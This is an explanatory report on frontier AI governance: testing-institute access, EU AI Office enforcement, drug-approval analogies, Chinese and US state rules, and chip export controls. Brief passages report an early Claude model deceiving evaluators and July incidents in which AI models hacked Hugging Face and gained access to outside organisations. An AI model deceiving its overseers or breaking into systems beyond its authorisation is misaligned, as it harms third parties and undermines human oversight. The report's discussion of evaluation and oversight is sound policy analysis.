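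An American developer has more reason to accept an invitation from CAISI than one from the British institute. CAISI belongs to the department that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 in June, and it had a part in lifting that order. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that turned CAISI down would break no law, but it would risk annoying a government that can cut off its customers, so refusal carries an expected loss in the model of compliance.

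### The withheld models

In September 2026 the two governments' wishes conflicted. Anthropic had launched a model called Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the AI Security Institute. The company said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to widen it. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them.

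The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official's explanation to Politico: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch a few months earlier. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or officials had applied it loosely, or it allowed the institute to test models before launch once the US review was complete.

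Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities is useful to whoever gets it first, and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. The institute's summer incident might have strengthened the security argument, but the official's reported reasons did not include the incident.

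A British official confirmed the story the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it held anything back. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

Anthropic had little reason to resist. The institute could offer it free expert testing but had no penalty to impose, while the White House could do it serious harm, as it had shown in June. Even a British law giving the institute a right of access might not have been enough. The obvious penalty would be exclusion from the British market, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there, so Britain would have had to threaten the company's other products or fine its British business.

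On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as part of a softer line on international AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The public record does not show whether British diplomacy helped or the Americans simply finished their own review.

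Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer because Anthropic had withheld it before the first report appeared. Even 17 days matters when testers may get only a few weeks with a model before its release. The institute's riskiest cyber tests were also on hold for part of this period. The institute regained access because the White House changed its mind, and it would have had no remedy otherwise.

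### Other ways to test

Open-weight models are a partial substitute for access to closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testers who lost access to closed models could still study similar abilities in open ones, and no developer or foreign government could stop them. But they would be doing so months after companies had released the most advanced closed models with those abilities.

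Governments could also cooperate. Ten other countries have set up bodies like the British institute, often with British help, and several national institutes and independent evaluators use its free testing software, Inspect. An international network of institutes, including the US one, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have run joint exercises to compare their methods, including one that tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Shared methods could make developers more willing to take part, because a developer might accept one test where it would refuse ten. But they do not give any member a right of access, and the September request came from the government of the network's most important member.

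Independent evaluators lack government backing. METR, a non-profit in California, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its users or works against its developer. It started with philanthropic grants, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri now list it among the firms in Britain's AI assurance industry. Neither source of funding guarantees independence, because donors can lose interest and a firm that sells services to the companies it assesses needs to keep them as clients.

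Terms of access vary between tests. In April 2025 METR reported that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning, which makes deception easier to detect. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, a condition METR disclosed.

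In 2025, Apollo found so much deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic against releasing that version, even for use inside the company. This is a rare public example of a tester recommending that a developer hold back a model. Anthropic published the advice, reported that further training had largely fixed the problem, and released the finished model. Anthropic was candid about this, and the advice may well have been useful, but the company itself decided whether the fix was good enough.

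### Powers on paper in twenty jurisdictions

Institutes outside Britain also commonly lack the power to act on their results. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer, among them the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They searched official texts up to 30 July 2026 for rules on general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that can do many tasks. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, test models, prohibit or monitor dangerous uses, and report serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

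The share was far lower for testing. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding, and only two of these put a duty on the organisation that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Ninety of the 136 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Most of the texts that called for tests did not specify what a model had to do to pass.

The study also lists 144 bodies with a role in governing AI. Nearly half have enforcement powers, but these are mostly ministries and older regulators of subjects such as finance or data protection. Schwab and colleagues classify nine as dedicated AI regulators, including the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian testing institutes. They found that neither these five nor any other named safety or evaluation institute in the sample had enforcement powers. The EU's AI Office was the only evaluating body that could act on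 its findings.

The percentages do not describe the world, because the researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately instead of at random and left out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. They also recorded legal powers, not what happens in practice. An expert on Japan told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A count of binding rules would miss this kind of pressure, as well as the pressure on American developers to cooperate with CAISI. The study is still fairly strong evidence that governments in these jurisdictions have mostly placed the technical experts and the legal power to punish in different organisations.

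### Should testers also enforce?

Separating testing from regulation has some advantages. A developer may give testers a model without safeguards, and admit what worries its engineers, because the testers cannot fine it. If they could, its lawyers would want to check every message. A tester can also call an engineer about a flaw the day it is found, whereas a regulator that wants to order a change usually has to give notice, hear objections and be ready to defend the order in court.

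Aviation provides some evidence for the argument about candour. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for pilots and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Pilots had a reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. The following year the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead, and it still runs the scheme.

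But the FAA also waives some penalties for pilots who report promptly. An AI testing institute cannot offer that incentive to a developer that faces no penalties. Voluntary testing also tends to miss the developers that most need it, since a careless company, or one with something to hide, is the least likely to volunteer. And testers who want access to the next model have a reason to describe the current one's faults gently, which can affect their judgement even if nobody asks them to hold back.

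A tester can have some legal powers without being a full regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can demand evidence by law but cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The Department of Transportation must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days, and the law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. A legislature could similarly give AI testers the right to examine models before release and require developers to answer their findings in writing, while leaving penalties to another body. Developers would probably be less open than with a purely voluntary tester, because they would expect bad findings to reach the regulator, but the testers would see models from companies that would never have invited them.

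The clause that the British government proposed in October 2026 would create a right to test AI models, but the US government could still ask developers to refuse. An American company that received such a request would have to decide which government could harm it more.

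## Regulators with legal powers

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. An AI company can release a new model in the European Union without permission, though the European Commission can fine it afterwards if it broke the rules. A developer that needs approval before sale must prove that its product is safe, whereas a regulator that acts after release must prove that the developer committed a breach.

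If a product needs approval, the company has to show that it is safe, so it stays off the market while its dangers are unknown. If the regulator has to prove a breach instead, the product can be sold in the meantime. Companies also have more reason to want a regulator well staffed when they need its approval. A backlog at the FDA costs drug companies sales, and since 1992 they have paid the agency fees that it uses to hire reviewers. A backlog at a regulator that has to prove breaches costs companies nothing.

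Requiring approval also makes offenders easier to catch. In the model of compliance, the chance of punishment is close to 1 for a company that openly sells an unapproved drug, because an inspector only has to see it on a pharmacy shelf. An official who suspects that an AI developer assessed its risks carelessly has to obtain the assessment, understand it and argue in court that it was careless. A drug company can still hide a bad trial result, and the FDA then faces the same difficulty as any other enforcer.

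### How the FDA gained its power over new drugs

American drug law at first applied only after a medicine was on sale. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let the government act against adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but companies did not have to test medicines before selling them. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

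The FDA could seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act. Inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, so the remaining six or so caused all the deaths.

Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a drug could still go on sale because an official was slow or overworked. In September 1960 an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, reached a newly hired medical officer, Frances Kelsey. She found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the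 drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where the manufacturer had given samples to doctors.

A 1962 law ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Both this reform and the earlier one were already before Congress when disaster struck. The earlier bill had been stuck there since 1933, and the 1962 law grew out of hearings that began with complaints about drug prices. The deaths and injuries gave reformers the votes they had lacked.

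### The steps of approval

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then tells the FDA that it plans to test it in people. The agency has 30 days to stop the trial. Phase 1 trials usually give the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand. Roughly one drug in ten that enters human trials reaches the market. Companies abandon most of the others themselves when the results are disappointing.

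The company then submits its data, and the FDA's own scientists reanalyse them. The agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six months if the drug would be a significant improvement. It can approve the drug or send a letter listing the problems with the application. After approval, it can demand further studies, change the label or withdraw the drug.

Trials of this size often miss rare side effects. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 people given it in a trial will die from it, but if ten million people later take it, about 1,000 will. The approval process can also miss more common problems. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated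 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

### Benefits and the cost of delay

Thalidomide is the standard example of drug approval protecting lives. But the number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year afterwards. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that patients had lost more from missing out on new medicines than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

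But other things were also making drugs harder to discover. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no such law for most of the period. By the late 1960s, the same research spending yielded about a sixth as many new drugs in the United States as at the start of the decade, and about a third as many in Britain. So the law may explain the remaining factor of about two, and Peltzman's simple comparison of years overstates the law's effect.

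Better evidence comes from the 1992 law on fees, which shortened reviews without changing the trials that companies had to run. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs that the FDA approved and companies later withdrew. This is strong evidence that reviews had been too slow, but it does not support abolishing them, because the faster reviews still relied on the same trials, and nobody can count the dangerous drugs that companies never submitted because they expected a refusal. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) also found that drugs approved just before the new deadlines ran into safety problems more often than others, which suggests that reviews can be too fast.

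Officials who approve drugs have a personal reason to be too slow. If they approve a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and may sue, but most patients who die waiting for a good drug never learn that it existed. AIDS patients were an exception. They knew about the experimental drugs, and in 1988 they protested outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency later began approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, on condition that the company finished its trials afterwards.

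Whether an extra year of testing is worthwhile depends on how bad the failures would be. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, but one such drug in 20 has a hidden fault that would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed. If another year of trials would catch four in five of these faults, it would save 0.05 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 400 lives on average, but the delay would lose nearly 1,000. If the fault would kill 100,000 people, the same year would save 4,000 lives on average, far more than the delay would lose.

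People who want approval for frontier AI models usually believe that failures could be extremely large or impossible to reverse, which puts them in the second case. It is harder for them to justify the 0.8, the share of faults that the test catches. Researchers can count deaths and recoveries in a drug trial, but an AI model's failure to do something dangerous in a test is weak evidence that it can't. If the test caught only one fault in 20, the year's delay would save only 250 lives even in the second case, and would still lead to nearly 1,000 deaths.

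### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but does not require approval before release. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, but need not wait for an answer.

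*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes increasingly severe powers. The office can demand documents. If the documents are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists alerts it to a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Evaluators can get access to the model through the developer's servers, and to its source code. The office can then order the company to comply or reduce a risk, and in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter in return.

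The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, so a company cannot safely ignore the early steps. The rules cover any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

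The office's capacity is more doubtful than its authority. Just before the new powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use them had 36 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The figures of 36 and over 40 may count slightly different groups. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that another 38 people would join the office.

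If all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. The policy group Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no enforcement powers, already has more technical staff than the enlarged unit would have.

National governments enforce other parts of the AI Act, and many have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

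### The first information requests

Published accounts disagree about when the AI Office first used its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models, dates the first information requests to 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, but *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September. On 1 September the Commission publicly confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

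In its letters, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, while only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked those developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

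Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright letters went to companies that had not published their training summaries or had not answered informal questions. The companies could ignore the Commission while it could not punish them. Now, if they don't answer a formal request, the Commission can issue another and then fine them. The number of companies that replied is not public, so it is too early to say how well the threat worked.

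The July break-ins were a harder case for the Commission. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

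It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce serious risks that may come from developing them. A developer could cite the exclusion to challenge the Commission if it tried to enforce that requirement. If the challenge succeeded, the office would have to wait for a model's release before acting on a danger that appeared months earlier in the laboratory.

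In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go beyond requests and use evaluations, market removal and fines. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine on any provider of a general-purpose model.

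Four months without a fine is normal for the Commission. The closest precedent is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, a few months after the main duties took effect, and fined it €120 million in December 2025. Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings, long before any fine. AI developers may respond the same way, but a company would probably go through several generations of models during a two-year case.

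In its guidance on the act, the European Commission says technical discussions with companies remain its "first tool of choice". These discussions can be as quick and candid as voluntary testing, but they work better if the company believes a penalty could follow.

A July 2026 amendment added to the office's work by putting it in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedures for these systems. The Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would protect a small team from losing cases because they take too long, but it would not speed them up.

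### Filing and testing in China

China comes closer to requiring approval before sale. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company submits its assessment to a provincial office, which can run its own tests on the service before the national office completes the filing. A company that launches before the filing is complete risks an order to stop.

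A national technical document sets pass marks. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and just over 600 by November 2025. Companies that build an app on another company's filed model go through a simpler local registration. The figures show that Chinese officials can check hundreds of services without halting the industry, but not how thorough the checks are. A count of refusals would help in judging that, but the regulator doesn't publish one.

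Enforcement continues alongside prior checks. The regulator reported that, in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, it dealt with more than 3,500 offending products, including apps and AI agents, and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content. Local offices have also warned small companies that offered access to ChatGPT without an assessment, and ordered them to stop.

Approval before sale protects people only from the dangers that the regulator tests for, and only once the law requires a test. The Chinese tests mostly check for content that the government forbids, along with discrimination, privacy violations and commercial wrongdoing. Passing them is little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The rules also exempt research and services that are not open to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally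 without filing.

### California and New York

Frontier developers in the United States face state laws that mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

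Each developer writes its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can break. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a US watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general does not appear to have penalised any company under the law.

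The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-ins of July 2026 may well fall outside the law. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found gaps in such reporting rules. For example, developers have no duty to report near misses, and nobody adds up related incidents that are each too small to report.

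New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. It covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Financial regulators are used to inspecting rich companies, so New York may have more capacity for oversight than a law office that acts only on complaints. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires outside audits.

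Congress is considering several proposals for federal regulation, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released, which would bring AI regulation closer to how the FDA treats drugs. Mills describes a separate bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

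### How large the fines are

A million dollars is a small sum to a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. The quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes, so the company took in about $128,000 a minute:

$1,000,000 ÷ $128,000 per minute ≈ 8 minutes

Suppose following a safety rule delayed a new model by a week, and the delay cost Anthropic only 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A $1 million fine would be far too low to deter a company that cared only about money, even if the state were certain to catch it. However, the penalty grows if a court finds many separate violations, and a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine itself.

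The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission calculates the percentage on the preceding year's turnover, so the maximum for a fast-growing company is much lower than 3% of its current turnover.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had been the same, its turnover for the year would have been $5.6 billion and the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million, less than one day's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the Commission could instead use four times the latest quarter's revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion. In general, if a company's turnover grows by a factor g in a year, the maximum fine is 3% ÷ g of its current turnover, or 0.25% with twelvefold growth.

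A fine in 2027 could reach at least $1 billion, because it would be based on 2026 revenue, and the growth rates that Fortune reported from the filing imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first three quarters of that year. The Commission could therefore threaten a larger fine by waiting, but the model in question would be in use in the meantime.

Removal from the market could cost more than any of these fines. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, a month's exclusion would cost it about $1.1 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate. European businesses that had built products on the model would also suffer and complain to their governments, so the company may doubt that the Commission would go through with a removal.

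In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and giving users more information and control over their data. The authority did not need to prove its whole case or impose a fine first. OpenAI had good reason to comply quickly, because it lost users every day the service was offline and the changes were cheap to make.

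### Whether one market's rules change products worldwide

European rules sometimes change how companies behave outside Europe, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, many companies rebuilt their data systems and then had no economic reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. If AI rules had the same effect, the AI Office could protect people in countries that have no such regulator.

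Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that European requirements will not spread to other markets, because a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary the paperwork. European customers would get full risk assessments and disclosures, while customers elsewhere would get only what their own laws require. Keeping two sets of documents is cheap because the expensive part, training the model, is already done. OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when it introduced an age check for new users in Italy and a form for EU users to object to the use of their data in training.

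Schwab and colleagues cite the counterargument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. A developer that trains a model to refuse help with a biological weapon would have to spend money to produce a second version without that training, and few customers would pay for it. Protection against theft also has to cover every copy of a model, because guarding the copy in Europe does little good if an identical one in Texas is unguarded.

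The reply is stronger for the most serious risks, while the first argument fits labels, consumer notices and customer documents. Some measures fall in between, such as a separate filter that checks requests to a model, which the developer can switch off for users in some countries. Published information is hard to confine to one market, since a researcher in Kenya can read a training summary that a company posted for the Commission.

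A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta did not offer EU users the versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. European rules therefore did not change the models released elsewhere. Developers are more likely to withhold a product when Europe is a small part of their sales or the rule is expensive to follow. A developer that needs revenue from European customers to pay for its computing is less able to withdraw.

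Chinese rules have also had a worldwide effect. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model for anyone to download. Users abroad found that it avoided or slanted answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even when they ran it on their own computers, because DeepSeek had trained much of this behaviour into the model. The following month the American company Perplexity released a retrained version with the censorship largely removed. Anyone with the same skills could also remove safety training from an open-weight model, even if a government had required that training.

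## Controls on exports and supplies

A developer can budget for a fine, but it cannot train a frontier model without chips or earn money from one without permission to serve customers. A government that controls the chips or the permission can impose a loss by withholding them, without first proving a breach. This gives the government leverage only if the developer cannot easily get around the refusal.

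The developer might buy from another supplier, use something else instead, or get the same goods from a smuggler. It will pick whichever adds least to its costs, and that sets the loss L in the model of compliance:

L = the smallest of (extra cost of another supplier, extra cost of a substitute, extra cost of smuggling)

A control therefore needs few suppliers, poor substitutes and goods that are easy to trace. Suppose a company wants to buy 10,000 chips from their only supplier at $30,000 each, or $300 million in all. Using slower chips would add $300 million to the cost of the project, and a smuggler would charge 40% extra, or $120 million. The company will reject any safety condition that costs it more than $120 million. If customs officers made smuggling so risky that the premium rose to 150%, or $450 million, the company would use the slower chips instead of smuggling, and L would stop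 at $300 million however many more officers the government hired.

### Enriched uranium

Reactor fuel meets the conditions for leverage unusually well. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Raising that share takes large, specialised plants, and four companies based in Russia, China and western Europe own nearly all the commercial capacity. A reactor built for this fuel cannot run on anything else. Operators account for the fuel by weight, and in most countries international inspectors check the accounts.

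The US company TerraPower planned a reactor in Wyoming that needed a more highly enriched fuel, which only Russia sold commercially. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower gave up on that source, and in December 2022 it announced a delay of at least two years.

Suppliers have also used nuclear exports to put pressure on governments. In the mid-1970s South Korea was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon and planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent fuel. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor, and South Korea dropped the purchase in January 1976. South Korea also relied on American troops for its defence, so losing the reactor was not the only risk it faced.

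India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel to the Indian power station at Tarapur. France agreed to supply the fuel instead in 1982, and India kept its weapons programme. The main exporters began coordinating through the Nuclear Suppliers Group after the 1974 test, but they did not agree until 1992 to sell only to states that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection.

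Pakistan learned to enrich uranium itself. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took designs for enrichment machines home to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. Exporting countries now restrict the machinery as well as the uranium.

### Advanced chips

The chips that train frontier models have few suppliers. The US company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Chips are much harder to trace than reactor fuel, and easier to replace, because a developer can use a larger number of slower ones.

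The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers American chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau's control list sets licensing requirements by product and destination. An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials judge applications for some products case by case and start from a presumption of denial for others, which usually blocks the sale.

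Nvidia's H200 was its second-best AI chip when President Trump announced a new policy in December 2025, and it moved from the first group to the second in January 2026. A US laboratory must test the chips before they go to China. Exporters must also provide certifications about supply and end users, according to Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. The government charges a 25% import tariff on the chips when they arrive from Taiwan. Export-control law forbids fees in connection with licences, and the Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether calling the charge a tariff avoids that ban. The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts on security grounds. In late February, however, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China,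 Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

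The rule counts computing as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Frontier developers train their models on many thousands of chips. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one customer's chips between them.

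The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary judged these countries to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security must enforce the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

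Suppliers reacted quickly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises findings by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business within about two weeks, and that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving those customers.

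### Smuggling and Chinese progress

A buyer in Malaysia can resell a server to China, and the exporter may never find out. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which prosecutors traced hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips through shell companies and false paperwork.

A larger investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports that a federal indictment in December accused the head of a Chinese electronics company that works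 with Megaspeed of conspiring to divert servers, though no court has yet tested the allegation.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, that is around a million chips. The estimate comes from one firm and could be far from the true figure, but even a quarter of that number would be a large leak.

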